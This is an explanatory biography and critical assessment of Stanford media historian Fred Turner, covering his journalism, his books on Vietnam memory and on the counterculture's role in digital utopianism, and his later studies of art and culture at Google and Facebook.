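# Fred Turner: from journalist to Stanford historian of media and technology culture

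## Who is Fred Turner, and how did a journalist become a historian of media?

Fred Turner (born 1961) is an American historian of media. He holds the Harry and Norman Chandler chair in Communication at Stanford University and writes about how new media technologies have changed American life since the Second World War. The best known of his five books is *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), which traces Silicon Valley's faith in technology to one wing of the counterculture, the youth movements of 1960s America that rejected mainstream society.

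That book is the main reason people outside universities read him. The editors of Logic, a magazine about technology, introduced Turner (2017), in *Don't Be Evil*, as one of the world's leading authorities on Silicon Valley, though interviewers often flatter their guests. Jasmine Sun said in *from counterculture to cyberculture (ft. fred turner)*, a podcast interview of July 2025, that she bought about thirty copies during the pandemic and got her friends to read the book with her.

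Turner writes in *Fred Turner*, a short author's note for booksellers, that a fascination with "communities of belief" connects his work. He wants to know how large numbers of people who have never met come to agree on how the world works, how such agreements change within a lifetime, and what part media play. He came to the question late, through newspaper work. He was past forty when he took his first professorship, and by then he had spent ten years as a freelance reporter and published a book about the memory of the Vietnam War.

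### Journalism, teaching and the doctorate

Turner took a BA in English and American literature at Brown University in 1984, winning a poetry prize there two years running, and an MA in English at Columbia in 1985. From 1986 to 1996 he worked as a freelance journalist based in Boston. According to *From the Electronic Frontier to the Anthropocene*, a long published conversation (Turner and Jandrić, 2015), he wrote for the Boston Phoenix, an alternative weekly; the Sunday magazine of the Boston Globe; The Progressive, a left-wing monthly; and the Pacific News Service, an alternative news agency.

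Short biographies tend to set out his life in blocks: journalist, teacher at Harvard and MIT, doctoral student, Stanford professor. A reader naturally takes the blocks for a sequence. The dates on Stanford University's *Fred Turner*, his faculty profile, do not fit one. Put next to the freelance years, they look like this:

| Years | Work or study |
|---|---|
| 1986–1996 | Freelance journalist |
| 1987–1992 | Instructor in English, Northeastern University |
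| 1989–1996 | Instructor, Harvard's Division of Continuing Education |
| 1989–2000 | Instructor, Harvard's Kennedy School of Government |
| 1990–1994 | Lecturer in foreign languages and literatures, MIT |
| 1990–2002 | Visiting instructor and lecturer in communication, MIT's Sloan School of Management |
| 1995–1996 | Lecturer in film and television, Boston University |
| 1996–2002 | Doctoral student in communication, UC San Diego |

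Turner was teaching almost from the start of his reporting career, and in 1990 he had posts at three universities at once. Teaching presumably paid some of the bills that freelance work did not.

More unusually, Turner kept his appointments at the Kennedy School and Sloan after he moved across the country to San Diego for graduate school in 1996. The first lasted until 2000 and the second until 2002, the year he received his doctorate. The profile doesn't give his hours, so he may have taught short courses or summer classes rather than commuting to Boston every week. He was active at Sloan during this time: he was up for a teaching award in 2000 and advised a cohort of MBA students in 2001. He therefore held a post at a business school for most of the dot-com boom, while writing a dissertation on where the boom's ideas had come from.

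The exact years in Turner's profile may be wrong. It gives the two Sloan titles dates that overlap for seven years, and it still lists him as an associate professor "to the present", a decade after his promotion. The general pattern is reliable enough, since many separate entries support it.

### Echoes of Combat

Turner's first book, *Echoes of Combat: The Vietnam War in American Memory*, came out of his reporting. Doubleday published it for general readers in 1996 under its Anchor imprint. To write it, he spent several years interviewing combat veterans in a programme of the Veterans Administration, the federal agency responsible for former soldiers' medical care. He told Sun that he was trying to understand how individual and collective suffering might be related.

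The book begins with Turner's claim that, since the war ended, Americans have wanted both to put Vietnam behind them and to relive it in detail through magazines, books and films. Clinicians see the same pattern in trauma survivors, who often avoid every reminder of what happened but find the memories flooding back. Turner treats the national pattern as a symptom too, and uses the framework of trauma recovery to interpret it. Survivors in therapy get better partly by working out a story about what happened, and Turner looked for the public equivalent of that story in films and television, political speeches, monuments, medical texts, veterans' testimony and the men's movement (the retreats and discussion groups in which American men of the period tried to recover a lost masculinity).

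According to the jacket copy reproduced by Human Rights Columbia, Turner concludes that the healing narratives of individuals have let Americans turn their recollections of aggression in Vietnam into "tales of national sacrifice". A veteran who tells his story as one of injury and recovery may be telling the truth about himself, but when a whole country adopts the same story, it casts itself as the injured party and leaves little room for the Vietnamese.

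Publishers Weekly briefly reviewed Turner's *Echoes of Combat* in 1996, the month before the book was published. The reviewer found it provocative, entertaining and careful, though at times like a psychiatrist's notebook. Turner argued that the men's movement was an attempt to repair a masculinity damaged by Vietnam, and that the key to the nation's "father longing" was its attitude to Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had run much of the war. The reviewer suspected that many readers would call this conclusion a stretch.

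It is a stretch, and not only in McNamara's case. A doctor can ask a veteran about his nightmares, but a country's films and speeches are made for all sorts of reasons, by people who mostly never saw combat. Calling them symptoms assumes that a country has a mind. Much of the argument still holds as a claim about how stories spread. Therapists and veterans worked out a way of talking about injury, and film-makers and politicians then used it for something else. A historian can check that claim without assuming a national psyche, and it is close to the kind of claim Turner went on to make about computers.

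The book also received some academic attention. Michael Anderegg reviewed it in the Journal of American History in 1997, and in 2001 the University of Minnesota Press published a second edition with a new introduction and a new subtitle, *Trauma, Memory, and the Vietnam War*.

### The first copy of Wired

When Turner finished the Vietnam book, he firmly associated computers with the military and large bureaucracies, which had owned them in the 1960s. Many Americans then saw the machines as inhuman. Turner likes to cite an anti-draft chant that played on the warning printed on computer punch cards: "I am a human being, do not fold, spindle, or mutilate!" He assumed the hippies had hated computers as much as anyone.

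In 1996 he moved to San Diego to start his doctorate and saw his first copy of *Wired*, a San Francisco magazine about digital technology. Turner and Jandrić give the fullest account of this moment. The pages were in psychedelic pinks, yellows, blues and greens, and in them Stewart Brand was promoting computers as instruments of countercultural change. Brand had been one of the Merry Pranksters, the novelist Ken Kesey's LSD-taking troupe, and had later founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide first published in 1968 to books and tools for people building communes. Turner could not understand how computers, a tool of the Cold War military state, had become an emblem of the counterculture in thirty years, or why people he had taken for leaders of an anti-war movement were now promoting them.

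Turner has told this story many times. The versions agree on the year, the magazine and his bafflement, but the details vary slightly. In Book Haven's *Hippies, cyberculture, fascism*, a Stanford blog post about another of his interviews, the magazine has the whole Earth and daisies on its cover. He tells Sun that he knew of these former hippies from his Vietnam research, and shortly afterwards says that he had not known them, because they lived so far from the veterans' world.

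The contrast between Boston and California also seems a bit too neat. By 1996 Turner had been teaching at MIT for six years, and MIT was home to the Media Lab, a centre of enthusiasm for digital technology and the subject of a 1987 book by Brand. Turner almost certainly knew about optimism about computers already, but he was probably seeing for the first time who was spreading it and the colours they used.

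The veterans made the question more pressing for Turner. Reading the *Catalog* later, he found a 1969 advertisement on how to get used military gear to wear in civilian life. The war was killing thousands of American soldiers that year, while the Californian publication was recommending their cast-offs for personal development. He told Sun that nobody with a feel for what those men had seen and done could have written it. He describes himself as "enormously pained" by the advertisement, which may help explain why his later work is severe about people who imagine they can leave politics and the body behind.

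### A reporter's method

Turner approached the puzzle by doing what he described to Sun as "the journalistic thing". He rummaged through *Wired* and worked backwards, asking where the writers and thinkers around the magazine had known one another before. He found that many of them had come together at the *Whole Earth Catalog*. He started with a list of names, whereas a historian of ideas might have looked for earlier statements of the idea of the liberating computer.

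Turner also approached both sides, as a reporter would in a dispute. He mentioned Brand to Todd Gitlin, a former leader of Students for a Democratic Society, the main student organisation of the New Left (the wing of the counterculture that tried to change politics through protest and organisation). Gitlin said, "Ugh, that guy." When Turner mentioned Gitlin to Brand, he got the same reply. The two men's dislike of each other was weak evidence, but it suggested to Turner that "the hippies" might have been two movements rather than one, and he decided to investigate.

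Turner did some of his research by counting. He sorted the contents of a catalogue hundreds of pages long by type and found that about 80 per cent of the items were books. That is a strange result for a publication meant to equip people for life on the land, and interviews would not have revealed it.

Following people in this way is good for establishing who knew whom and who carried a vocabulary from one setting to another. It shows less about what everyone else thought. A network of writers can be well connected and very quotable without having persuaded the engineers nearby, and showing that it did persuade them takes different evidence.

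Graduate school taught Turner a good deal that journalism had not. His dissertation, listed in UC San Diego's *Graduate Alumni*, had the same main title as his later book, but its subtitle was "How Stewart Brand and the Whole Earth Catalog Brought Us Wired Magazine". That subtitle is still a reporter's, with a named person and a current magazine to be explained. In the book's subtitle, "the Rise of Digital Utopianism" replaced "Wired Magazine". Michael Schudson, a sociologist and historian of American newspapers, chaired the dissertation committee. The other members were Geoffrey Bowker, Chandra Mukerji and Steven Epstein, who study science and technology as social activities; Robert Horwitz, who works on communications policy; and Lev Manovich, a theorist of new media.

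That mixture fits Turner's later complaint, in Culture Digitally's brief questionnaire *Fred Turner*, that cultural historians like him needed to take technology much more seriously as a force for change, and that historians of technology needed to do the same for culture. Asked for the one insight from his field that others should use, he answered "History matters." He explained that people make culture in particular forms for historical reasons, and not only because of the technology and commercial conditions of the moment.

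### Stanford

Turner joined Stanford's Department of Communication in 2003 as an assistant professor, though he is often mistakenly said to have started as an associate professor. Stanford lists him as an assistant professor from 2003 to 2009 and an associate professor from 2010. UC San Diego's alumni list also gives assistant professor as his first job after the doctorate, and Edge's *Fred Turner*, a biographical note from about 2007, gives the same title. The difference matters a little because an associate professorship is normally a tenured post, and Turner published his best-known book while he was still an assistant professor.

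Turner became director of Stanford's Program in Science, Technology and Society in 2011. He received his named chair in 2015. He headed the department from 2015 to 2018 and has headed it again since 2024. He also holds courtesy appointments in history and art history, and is a faculty affiliate of the university's institute for human-centred AI.

His fellowships gave him time to write. He spent 2007–08 at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), a research centre at Stanford where scholars spend a year together on their own work. Its newsletter records a second stay in 2014–15 (CASBS 2017). In 2022–23 he held a Guggenheim Fellowship and a fellowship at the Stanford Humanities Center. The Guggenheim Foundation's *Fred Turner* describes his long-standing interest in how the consensus of one era gives way to the orthodoxies of another, a description that could also fit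 the Vietnam book.

He has taught a course on digital media since he arrived, and his students' complaints about it roughly track public opinion. He told Logic that in 2003 they found him too negative and thought he should assign Apple's website instead. Later students asked why he was so positive. Turner dates the change to 2013, when the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by the American government.

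Turner did not give up journalism. Stanford University's *Fred Turner*, a more recent biography from its ethics centre, says he has written for Harper's, The New York Times Magazine, The American Prospect and two German papers, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and Die Zeit. In 2011 he and two co-authors published an article on "computational journalism", the use of software to help reporters find stories in public databases. In the conversation with Jandrić, he worried that digital media had made it hard to pay for investigative reporting and for long analysis of the sort "you can only write if you cover something for a long time". By then he had been covering Stewart Brand's circle for nearly twenty years, first as a doctoral student and then as a salaried professor.

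## What did From Counterculture to Cyberculture argue, and does it hold up?

In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, Turner examines why computers, which 1960s protesters had hated, came to look like instruments of freedom. He had come across this puzzle in *Wired*. By the mid-1990s Nicholas Negroponte, head of MIT's Media Lab, was promising that the internet would "flatten organizations, globalize society, decentralize control, and help harmonize people".

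In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, Turner accepts that computers came to seem liberating partly because they shrank and people could link them by telephone. But a firm can also use a desktop computer to bind its staff more tightly to the office, and a shop can use one to gather facts about its customers. Nothing in the hardware makes it liberating, so somebody had to attach that idea to it. Turner argues that Stewart Brand and the journalists and entrepreneurs around him, whom he calls the Whole Earth network, did this.

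### Two movements in one decade

Turner suspected that "the hippies" had been two movements, and he built the book around that distinction. The New Left grew out of the civil rights struggle and the 1964 protests for free speech at Berkeley, and it wrote statements, chose leaders and held news conferences. The other movement, which Turner named the New Communalists, came out of Beat writing, Zen Buddhism and LSD. Its members thought that a cold, mechanical way of thinking produced bureaucracies and wars. They concluded that marching was pointless and that they should instead change their own consciousness and live differently among friends.

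Americans founded many communes in the late 1960s and early 1970s, though how many is unclear. Turner's 2005 journal article *Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy*, which covers some of the same ground as the book, cites estimates that Americans founded some 600 communes in the two centuries before 1965 and between 2,000 and 6,000 in the next seven years. In the book's introduction, Turner writes that tens of thousands of young people set out to found communes between 1967 and 1970. In 2025 he told Sun that between 750,000 and a million people had entered communal living. Even if there were 6,000 communes, that would mean at least 125 people per commune. People came and went, so the total who passed through may have been large, but Turner doesn't give enough evidence for the 2025 figure.

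The division between the two movements is blurry, and their names describe two ideas of how to change the world better than they describe two sets of people. Lee Felsenstein was an engineer, a veteran of the Free Speech Movement and an anti-war activist, which would place him in the New Left, but he also regarded the *Whole Earth Catalog* as a kind of Bible. In 1971 he joined Resource One, a project to put public computer terminals around the Bay Area. Several of its programmers had left Berkeley in protest at the invasion of Cambodia, and some of its money came from the party Brand threw to mark the *Catalog*'s closure. Turner reports all this himself and acknowledges that the movements sometimes overlapped.

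### What the hippies took from the war laboratories

Turner found that the New Communalists had borrowed heavily from Cold War science, although historians had tended to treat the counterculture as a revolt against it.

During the Second World War, scientists, soldiers and engineers in military laboratories worked together across ranks and disciplines, in a loose and entrepreneurial style quite unlike the bureaucratic stereotype. They also developed a shared language, cybernetics, the science of control and communication associated with the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It describes machines, people and societies as information systems. This language appealed to young people who hated nuclear weapons and had grown up expecting a nuclear war. Turner thinks they found it comforting to picture the globe as a single pattern of information, in which harmony might be possible.

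The architect and inventor Buckminster Fuller gave the New Communalists a way to act on the idea. Fuller believed that industry had concentrated the world's resources and that a "comprehensive designer" should take its products and use them for individual growth. The military used his geodesic domes to house radar before hippies lived in them. The New Communalists also used stereos, strobe lights and LSD for individual growth. At the Trips Festival of 1966, which Brand helped to organise, people in fluorescent paint watched themselves dance on closed-circuit television. The New Communalists had rejected large-scale technology but still embraced small-scale tools, and Turner argues that this made it possible for the personal computer to be seen later as another such tool.

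### Reading the Catalog

In the spring of 1968, Brand saw his friends leaving San Francisco to live on the land. He had just inherited $100,000 in stock, and he thought of L.L.Bean, the mail-order company for outdoor gear. The first *Whole Earth Catalog* came out that year, with 133 items on 61 pages. They included a one-man sawmill, books by Fuller and a $4,900 Hewlett-Packard desktop calculator. Each entry gave a short review, a price and where to order the item, since readers could not order from the *Catalog* itself. Brand paid reviewers ten dollars. The 1971 edition sold more than a million copies and won a National Book Award.

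About 80 per cent of the items Turner counted in the *Catalog* were books, which he took as evidence that it had never mainly been about farming. "The turn toward the immaterial had already happened," he told Sun. Brand was offering readers a way to see the whole world as information, which they could search for whatever would improve their own lives. The *Catalog* also printed its contributors' addresses, so readers could find out where the other hippies were.

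The count is not strong enough evidence by itself. A student from the suburbs who wanted to keep goats needed a book about goats more than a backhoe, and books are cheap to post. Most practical guides for beginners would probably favour books too. Better evidence comes from the items that had no use on a farm, such as the calculator and Wiener's *Cybernetics*, and from how computer engineers saw the *Catalog*. Alan Kay, who worked on early personal computers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto (PARC), recalled that he and his colleagues saw it as "a print version of what the Internet was going to be". He said this in 2004, when the Internet was already widespread. But he also remembered taking PARC's librarian to Brand's shop and buying a copy of every book in it for the laboratory's library, which is harder to attribute to hindsight.

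Turner calls what Brand had made a "network forum", a place where members of separate groups meet, work on something together and come to think of themselves as one community. He built the term from two ideas in the study of science. One is the "boundary object", such as a museum's map, which different specialists can all use without giving up their own fields. The other is the "trading zone", a laboratory where specialists develop a simplified common language to get work done. In the *Catalog*, Brand printed letters from technology researchers beside reports from rural communes. Commune members could then feel that their projects belonged with the engineers', and engineers could think of circuits as tools for changing consciousness. Each group gained some standing from the other, and Brand, who knew both, became the man journalists and executives asked to explain them.

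The people who met there already had much in common. Brand kept the Vietnam War almost entirely out of the *Catalog*, and when a reader complained, he replied that "any guilt-based action towards anyone" could only make things worse. In the review *Fred Turner, From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, the television scholar McCarthy (2008) takes this reply as a sign of how far the politics of personal transformation was from any radical politics.

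### Life without rules

Turner expected the communes to be open and equal, but he found them "incredibly segregated by race", as he told Sun. He also found that they kept to conventional sex roles and that charismatic men dominated them. The internet scholar Zuckerman (2007), in *fred turner the rhetoric of cyberutopianism*, notes the book's statement that virtually all the back-to-the-landers were white. He thinks it leads to a further criticism, that people love online communities because they meet others like themselves there.

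Turner argued in Turner and Jandrić that the communes were wrong to abolish formal government, which their members wanted to replace with a shared consciousness. Somebody still had to decide who did what, and without rules people fell back on the habits they had brought with them. Men ran the meetings while women baked bread and minded the children. Poor people of colour often lived just outside the gates.

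Some of the evidence fits well. The few communes that lasted tended to have firm rules and often a religion. But the New Left had officers, votes and written resolutions, and women there complained of much the same treatment. Their complaints helped start the women's liberation movement. So the lack of rules can't be the whole cause. It may explain why the communes were so bad at correcting the problem, since a member who objected couldn't call a vote or run for office.

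### From the WELL to Newt Gingrich

Most of the communes had disappeared by the mid-1970s. In Turner's account, Brand's circle outlasted them and carried its way of talking about technology into three later ventures.

In 1985 Larry Brilliant, a former commune-dweller who sold computer conferencing systems, asked Brand to put the *Catalog* online as a set of discussion topics. Brand preferred to let users choose their own topics. The result was the Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link, or WELL, an early online community that people dialled into over a telephone line. It cost eight dollars to subscribe and two dollars an hour, when rival systems charged twenty-five. Three of its first managers had spent years on the Farm, a large commune in Tennessee, and they ran the WELL with as little authority as they could. Members could use a "Bozo filter" to hide another member's remarks from their own screens.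 In the first six years the managers expelled three people and let all three back in.

Howard Rheingold, the member who made the phrase "virtual community" famous, wrote about the WELL as a place of friendship. In a memoir on the WELL's site, he traces the WELL to the *Catalog* and the hippies of Haight-Ashbury, so Turner didn't invent that connection. Turner adds an account of the job market. In the early 1980s, people in the Bay Area's computer industry stayed in a job for two or three years on average and needed contacts to find the next one. Reva Basch, a freelance researcher, wrote well enough on the WELL that a newspaper columnist noticed her and hired her as a holiday replacement, which led to a well-paid column of her own. Friendship and looking for work had become hard to tell apart. Another member, Carmen Hermosillo, decided that she had been turning her own thoughts into a commodity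 for the company that owned the system.

The WELL had only about 6,600 members in 1992, and some seventy of them wrote half of what appeared there. But its managers gave free accounts to journalists, including staff from the *New York Times*, *Time* and the *Wall Street Journal*, which largely explains how a few thousand Californians shaped the public idea of life online.

Brand also co-founded the Global Business Network, a consultancy that advised large companies, including Royal Dutch Shell, on how the future might turn out. *Wired* launched in 1993 with Kevin Kelly, a former editor of Brand's *Whole Earth Review*, as executive editor. Kelly saw the world as a set of interlocking information systems that were wearing away the old bureaucracies. In that view, the people who lived online and the people who wanted to deregulate business were on the same side. The magazine celebrated both,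 and in 1995 it put Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, on its cover.

Gingrich despised the drugs and free love of the New Communalists, but Turner argues that he shared almost everything else with them, including a liking for elites with powerful technology, for starting companies and for getting round traditional government. The New Communalists had given up on politics in the 1960s because they thought the state was corrupt, and thirty years later the free-market right was offering them a politics with a much smaller state.

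This shows that the two groups could get along, but not that their alliance changed anything. A court settlement had broken up the AT&T telephone monopoly in 1984, nine years before *Wired* existed, and Republicans already thought regulation was bad. The magazine probably did more to improve deregulation's image than to help it through Congress.

### Did business co-opt the counterculture?

When Sun spoke to him, Turner disputed the story many people tell, in which the hippies built something free and generous and business then took it over. He called the habit of mind behind it the "Bambi Syndrome", after the film in which all is well until someone shoots the mother. He pointed out that Brand had always been involved in commerce. Brand started a catalogue when he wanted to change society, and he and his friend Paul Hawken, who founded a garden-supply company, thought business was the best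 means of social change.

On Turner's account, the founders of early internet culture turned away from politics at the start and left themselves with no means of resisting corporate power. There would then be no free culture to recover for those who believe that the early internet had one and that corporations spoiled it.

Turner has the stronger case about Brand's circle. The *Catalog* recommended the *Wall Street Journal*, and the WELL's founders wanted it both to be a community and to make a profit. But Turner also told Sun that the same was "true of the New Communalists generally", and he hasn't shown that. Brand published a catalog, so he is a poor guide to what the whole movement thought about commerce. Turner himself mentioned "the anticommercial bent of the back-to-the-land movement" in a 2005 article. The Farm's members pooled everything they had until debt helped to end the arrangement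 in 1983. Resource One's volunteers wanted a public information exchange, and the Homebrew Computer Club, which Felsenstein helped to start, had a strong custom of sharing before some of its members founded companies, including Apple. The old story of idealists and businessmen fits those people fairly well.

Turner is more careful in the book's introduction than in the interview. He grants "some truth" to the co-optation story and objects mainly that it has "hardened into legend".

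### Two rival histories

John Markoff, a technology reporter for the *New York Times*, published *What the Dormouse Said* in 2005, a year before Turner's book. He ties the personal computer to the same counterculture, and the two books share many of their characters. Markoff focuses on the people who built the machines and how drugs, protest and communal living affected their work, while Turner focuses on how the machines acquired a meaning. Turner draws on Markoff to show that industry engineers and hobbyists lived side by side around Menlo Park.

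Turner is warier than Markoff of giving the hippies credit for the technology. Brand had given them that credit in a 1995 *Time* article headlined "We Owe It All to the Hippies". Turner counters with the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose group at the Stanford Research Institute invented the mouse. Engelbart tried LSD and visited communes, but he got his central idea from an article he read as a Navy radar technician in 1946, and the Defense Department paid for much of his group's work from 1963. When Engelbart showed his system to three thousand engineers in San Francisco in 1968, Brand operated a video camera. In a paper on the Hackers' Conference, a gathering of programmers that Brand helped stage, Turner cites Markoff and agrees that some programmers were hippies, but calls this "only a piece of the puzzle".

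Joy Lisi Rankin's *A People's History of Computing in the United States* (2018) is a more serious challenge because it studies a different group, the students and teachers at places such as Dartmouth College, the University of Illinois and the schools of Minnesota. In the 1960s and 1970s, they shared large computers through terminals, writing programs, playing games and sending one another messages. Their computing was personal and sociable years before the WELL. Public money paid for it, and most of these students and teachers had no interest in communes.

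One of Turner's own examples, Bob Albrecht, supports her, because he brought the idea of computing for everyone from the classroom and took largely a style from Brand. Albrecht had been teaching computing in public schools since the early 1960s, and he already thought of the computer as something a person could learn with when he took an office in 1968 at the institute that housed the *Catalog*. Four years later he helped found the *People's Computer Company*, a newspaper for hobbyists with a circulation of eight thousand, whose staff laid out the first issues on the *Catalog*'s equipment. Its January 1975 cover showed the Altair, an early kit computer, standing in a desert as though it were camping gear.

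That weakens Turner's argument less than it might seem to, since he set out to explain the style. But a reader could naturally but wrongly conclude from his book that friendly computing began in California.

### How much can one network explain?

The most damaging criticism is that Turner attributes too much to Brand's friends. Marjory Blumenthal made it in *How the Internet Got Its Groove*, a 2007 review in Issues in Science and Technology. She had spent the 1990s in Washington running the National Research Council's board on computing and telecommunications, so she knew the part of the story he left out. Turner makes Gingrich his main politician of the decade and almost ignores Al Gore, though the Clinton administration had a task force and an advisory committee on information infrastructure well before Gingrich became Speaker. Blumenthal thought the discussions these groups started were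 as influential as *Wired*. She also doubted whether anyone could measure how widely people had read the thinkers Turner relies on, and she called his portrait of Brand and his friends "provincial".

Gore isn't wholly missing. McCarthy notes a scene in which John Perry Barlow, a former Grateful Dead lyricist and one of Brand's circle, advises him aboard Air Force Two. But the scene presents Gore as someone for the network to influence, which supports Blumenthal's point.

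Turner comes closest to a reply in the book's introduction, which he wrote before her review. He says that he is not writing Brand's biography, and that he treats Brand both as an influential man and as an example of a new way of working. This doesn't meet the objection. If Brand is an example, other networks should have been doing similar things, and comparing his network with one of them, perhaps Gore's, would have shown how much difference Brand's network made.

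Turner also says far less about venture capital than about military funding, which he rightly credits with paying for much of the research and nurturing the working style he traces. The imbalance matters because investors decided which of the new companies would survive and had good reason to promote the idea that computers would make people freer. The book argues persuasively that Brand's circle supplied much of the wording of digital utopianism, the belief that networked computers will by themselves make society freer and more equal. But it leaves open how far that belief would have spread if nobody had profited from it.

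### Prizes and translations

Reviewers mostly admired *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*. On the book's University of Chicago Press page, which features selected praise, Ross Knox Bassett of the *Journal of American History* calls it important for anyone who teaches or writes about the 1960s. Stephen Barley, in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, recommends it partly for "the deep chill it leaves behind".

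*From Counterculture to Cyberculture* won three prizes in 2007. The Association of American Publishers gave it the Professional and Scholarly Publishing Award for Excellence, as the best book in communication and cultural studies. The Media Ecology Association gave it the Lewis Mumford Award for Outstanding Scholarship in the Ecology of Technics, and the Carl Couch Center for Social and Internet Research gave it the James W. Carey Media Research Award. In 2008 the American Sociological Association's section on communication and information technology gave it a special mention in its CITASA Book Award.

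Stanford University dates the book's French and Chinese translations to 2013, but the French publisher, C&F éditions, claims copyright from 2012. The corrected French edition (2021) has a preface by Dominique Cardon on "the hippie origins of the digital revolution". This is close to a claim that Brand made in *Time* and Turner had criticised.

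## What has he written about media and Silicon Valley since then?

After *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, Turner found a new subject in the lobby of Google's headquarters. He told Sun that he went there to see a friend, expecting "people in tweed", as at IBM, and saw photographs of shirtless people spinning fire. The pictures came from Burning Man, a week-long festival in the Nevada desert whose participants build a temporary city and burn a forty-foot effigy of a man. Turner wanted to know why a large technology firm would decorate its offices with these pictures. Much of his work since then has been about how technology companies use art, politics and religion to explain themselves.

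### Burning Man at Google

*Burning Man at Google* (Turner, 2009) starts with a change in how firms like Google make things. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler coined the term "commons-based peer production" for the way volunteers build Wikipedia or open-source software. They gather in a shared space, choose their own projects and work for reputation or pleasure. Turner saw Google doing something similar for profit. Google asked its engineers to spend a fifth of their time on their own projects, and according to an internal survey, half the products it launched in late 2005 had begun that way. Google News started as a script that the engineer Krishna Bharat wrote to gather news for himself after the attacks of September 2001 and then emailed to his colleagues.

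A firm that works like this needs employees who treat the job as a calling, and Turner thinks the festival helped them feel that way. One group he studied, the Mad Scientists, were almost all engineers. In 2006 they built a ring of LED lights to surround the man, doing nearly all the manufacturing at their leader's suburban house. When the project ran almost $20,000 over budget, members paid the difference themselves. They worked in a team, to a deadline and in front of their peers, much as they did at the office, but they were making art for a community that officially did without money. Turner compares the festival to the churches of the industrial age, where factory workers could feel on Sunday that their labour had a moral purpose.

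Google also used the festival directly. In the summer of 2006 it sent a plane to photograph the desert, and long-time participants began working with its staff on a virtual model of the city for Google Earth, with neither side paying the other. One volunteer hoped that Google would treat their patch of desert as a Petri dish.

Turner attended Burning Man for four days in each of two years and formally interviewed 25 long-time participants, many from groups with strong Silicon Valley links. This is good evidence of what the festival meant to its keenest engineers, but it can't show how many of their colleagues cared about it, and nobody kept statistics on participants' jobs. Turner also claims that the festival helped create new wealth, but his main example is a mapping project that had not yet earned any money.

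His later recollections are less reliable than the article. He told Sun that 13,000 or 14,000 people attended in 2006, but the article puts the previous year's attendance at more than 35,000. By 2018 his interest had shifted, and he said in an interview in Machine Design's *Burning Man and Silicon Valley's Tech Culture* that he would now want to study how systems built for utopian ends "lose their political mojo".

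### The Democratic Surround

Turner's next book, *The Democratic Surround* (2013), went back to the years before the counterculture. In the interview that Book Haven describes, he said he had thought of the Cold War as a black-and-white world that the hippies turned into colour. When he read about the 1940s and 1950s, he found people already protesting against mass media and mass culture, and he wrote about them in the book.

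The protest began in the 1930s, when many American intellectuals feared that radio and film had helped Hitler by fixing a whole population's attention on one source and one charismatic leader. Yet the United States would need propaganda of its own if it went to war. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson were among those who looked for propaganda that would not train people to obey. They favoured environments with many images and sounds, in which people would have to choose what to attend to and interpret it for themselves. Refugee artists from the Bauhaus, the German design school, knew how to build them. Turner calls such an environment a "surround".

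One of his main examples is *The Family of Man*, which the photographer Edward Steichen staged at New York's Museum of Modern Art in 1955. Steichen hung some five hundred photographs from around the world at different sizes and heights, and visitors found their own way among them. Turner takes seriously its makers' hope that people who practised choosing among photographs of different kinds of people would become more tolerant citizens, though critics have often dismissed the show as sentimental Cold War propaganda. He then traces this kind of exhibition into the multimedia art of the 1960s, so the hippies who used strobe lights had inherited something from wartime social scientists as well as from the military laboratories described in his previous book.

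Turner acknowledges that the surround was also controlling. Visitors could choose only among pictures that Steichen had selected. Turner makes much the same complaint about consumer choice when he talks to Sun: "Do they want it if it's all that they have on offer?"

The Society for Cinema and Media Studies gave Turner its Katherine Singer Kovács Award in 2013. Stanford lists the award without naming the winning work. The most likely candidate is his 2012 article on *The Family of Man* in the journal Public Culture, since the book didn't come out until the end of 2013.

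After the book, Turner became much gloomier about what the surround had led to. In *Machine Politics*, an essay for Harper's, Turner (2019) calls it a deep irony that the media "that enable today's authoritarians were first dreamed up to defeat them". For decades, media theorists had assumed that if everyone could broadcast, no dictator could dominate. In the Book Haven interview, Turner gives Donald Trump's use of Twitter as a counterexample. Trump voiced a grievance in a medium that felt personal, and other media repeated it. Because there was no centre, the repetitions together amplified him more than a single broadcaster could have.

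This is a good reason to doubt that decentralisation protects democracy by itself, but weaker evidence that decentralisation helped Trump. One company owned Twitter, and a network television show had made him a national celebrity long before he ran for president. The newspapers and cable channels that repeated his tweets were traditional mass media. His rise may show how much centralised media survived within a system people had called decentralised.

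### Posters at Facebook

Nine years after the Google article, Turner (2018) published a similar study, *The arts at Facebook*. It describes a reception area in Menlo Park where visitors sign a non-disclosure agreement on an iPad beneath a poster that reads "BE OPEN". A portrait of Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers, hangs nearby. Facebook's own employees are not unionized, although the contract staff who guard its buildings and run its kitchens are.

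Facebook had two programmes for producing such art. The Analog Research Laboratory began in 2010, when the designers Ben Barry and Everett Katigbak quietly took over an unused warehouse and started printing slogans, including "Move fast and break things". They had heard many of the slogans around the office. The Artist in Residence Program followed in 2012 and invited painters to work on the walls while programmers coded around them.

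Turner contrasts Facebook's murals with the art collection of the Chase Manhattan Bank, which was started in 1959 and grew to more than 30,000 works. A bank that hung an expensive painting showed that it could afford one. Facebook's murals would disappear if the company changed buildings. Turner thinks they displayed something that mattered more to its business, its power to turn people's feelings and beliefs into material it could use. He borrows the term "surveillance capitalism" from the scholar Shoshana Zuboff for businesses that monitor people's behaviour and sell what they learn to advertisers and others. On his reading, Huerta's portrait had lost its connection to strikes and contracts and become one more sign of personal identity, so employees could admire her without thinking about a union.

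His best evidence is a small red paperback that Facebook employees found on their desks in late 2012, after the company gained its billionth user. It contained photographs of punks at the Berlin Wall and a graffiti fist, along with the statement that Facebook "was not originally created to be a company". It also reprinted an email from Mark Zuckerberg, headed "Please resign", to whichever employee had talked to a reporter. Zuckerberg called the leak an act of betrayal. This reminds Turner of the communes, where anyone who disagreed with the leader could seem to have a character flaw.

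Turner toured the campus three times, once under a public relations officer's supervision. He interviewed the two programmes' directors, one of the laboratory's founders and half a dozen artists, but he couldn't interview current employees outside the arts programmes. He therefore knows what the makers of the posters wanted. Scott Boms, the laboratory's director, wanted to make a more diverse workforce feel welcome, an aim Turner finds hard not to admire. But Turner has no evidence that seeing Huerta's image made any engineer think less about unions, and the likenesses he sees between the murals and Facebook's website are ingenious but nearly impossible to test. The red book needs less interpretation because the company itself printed the threat in it and gave everyone a copy.

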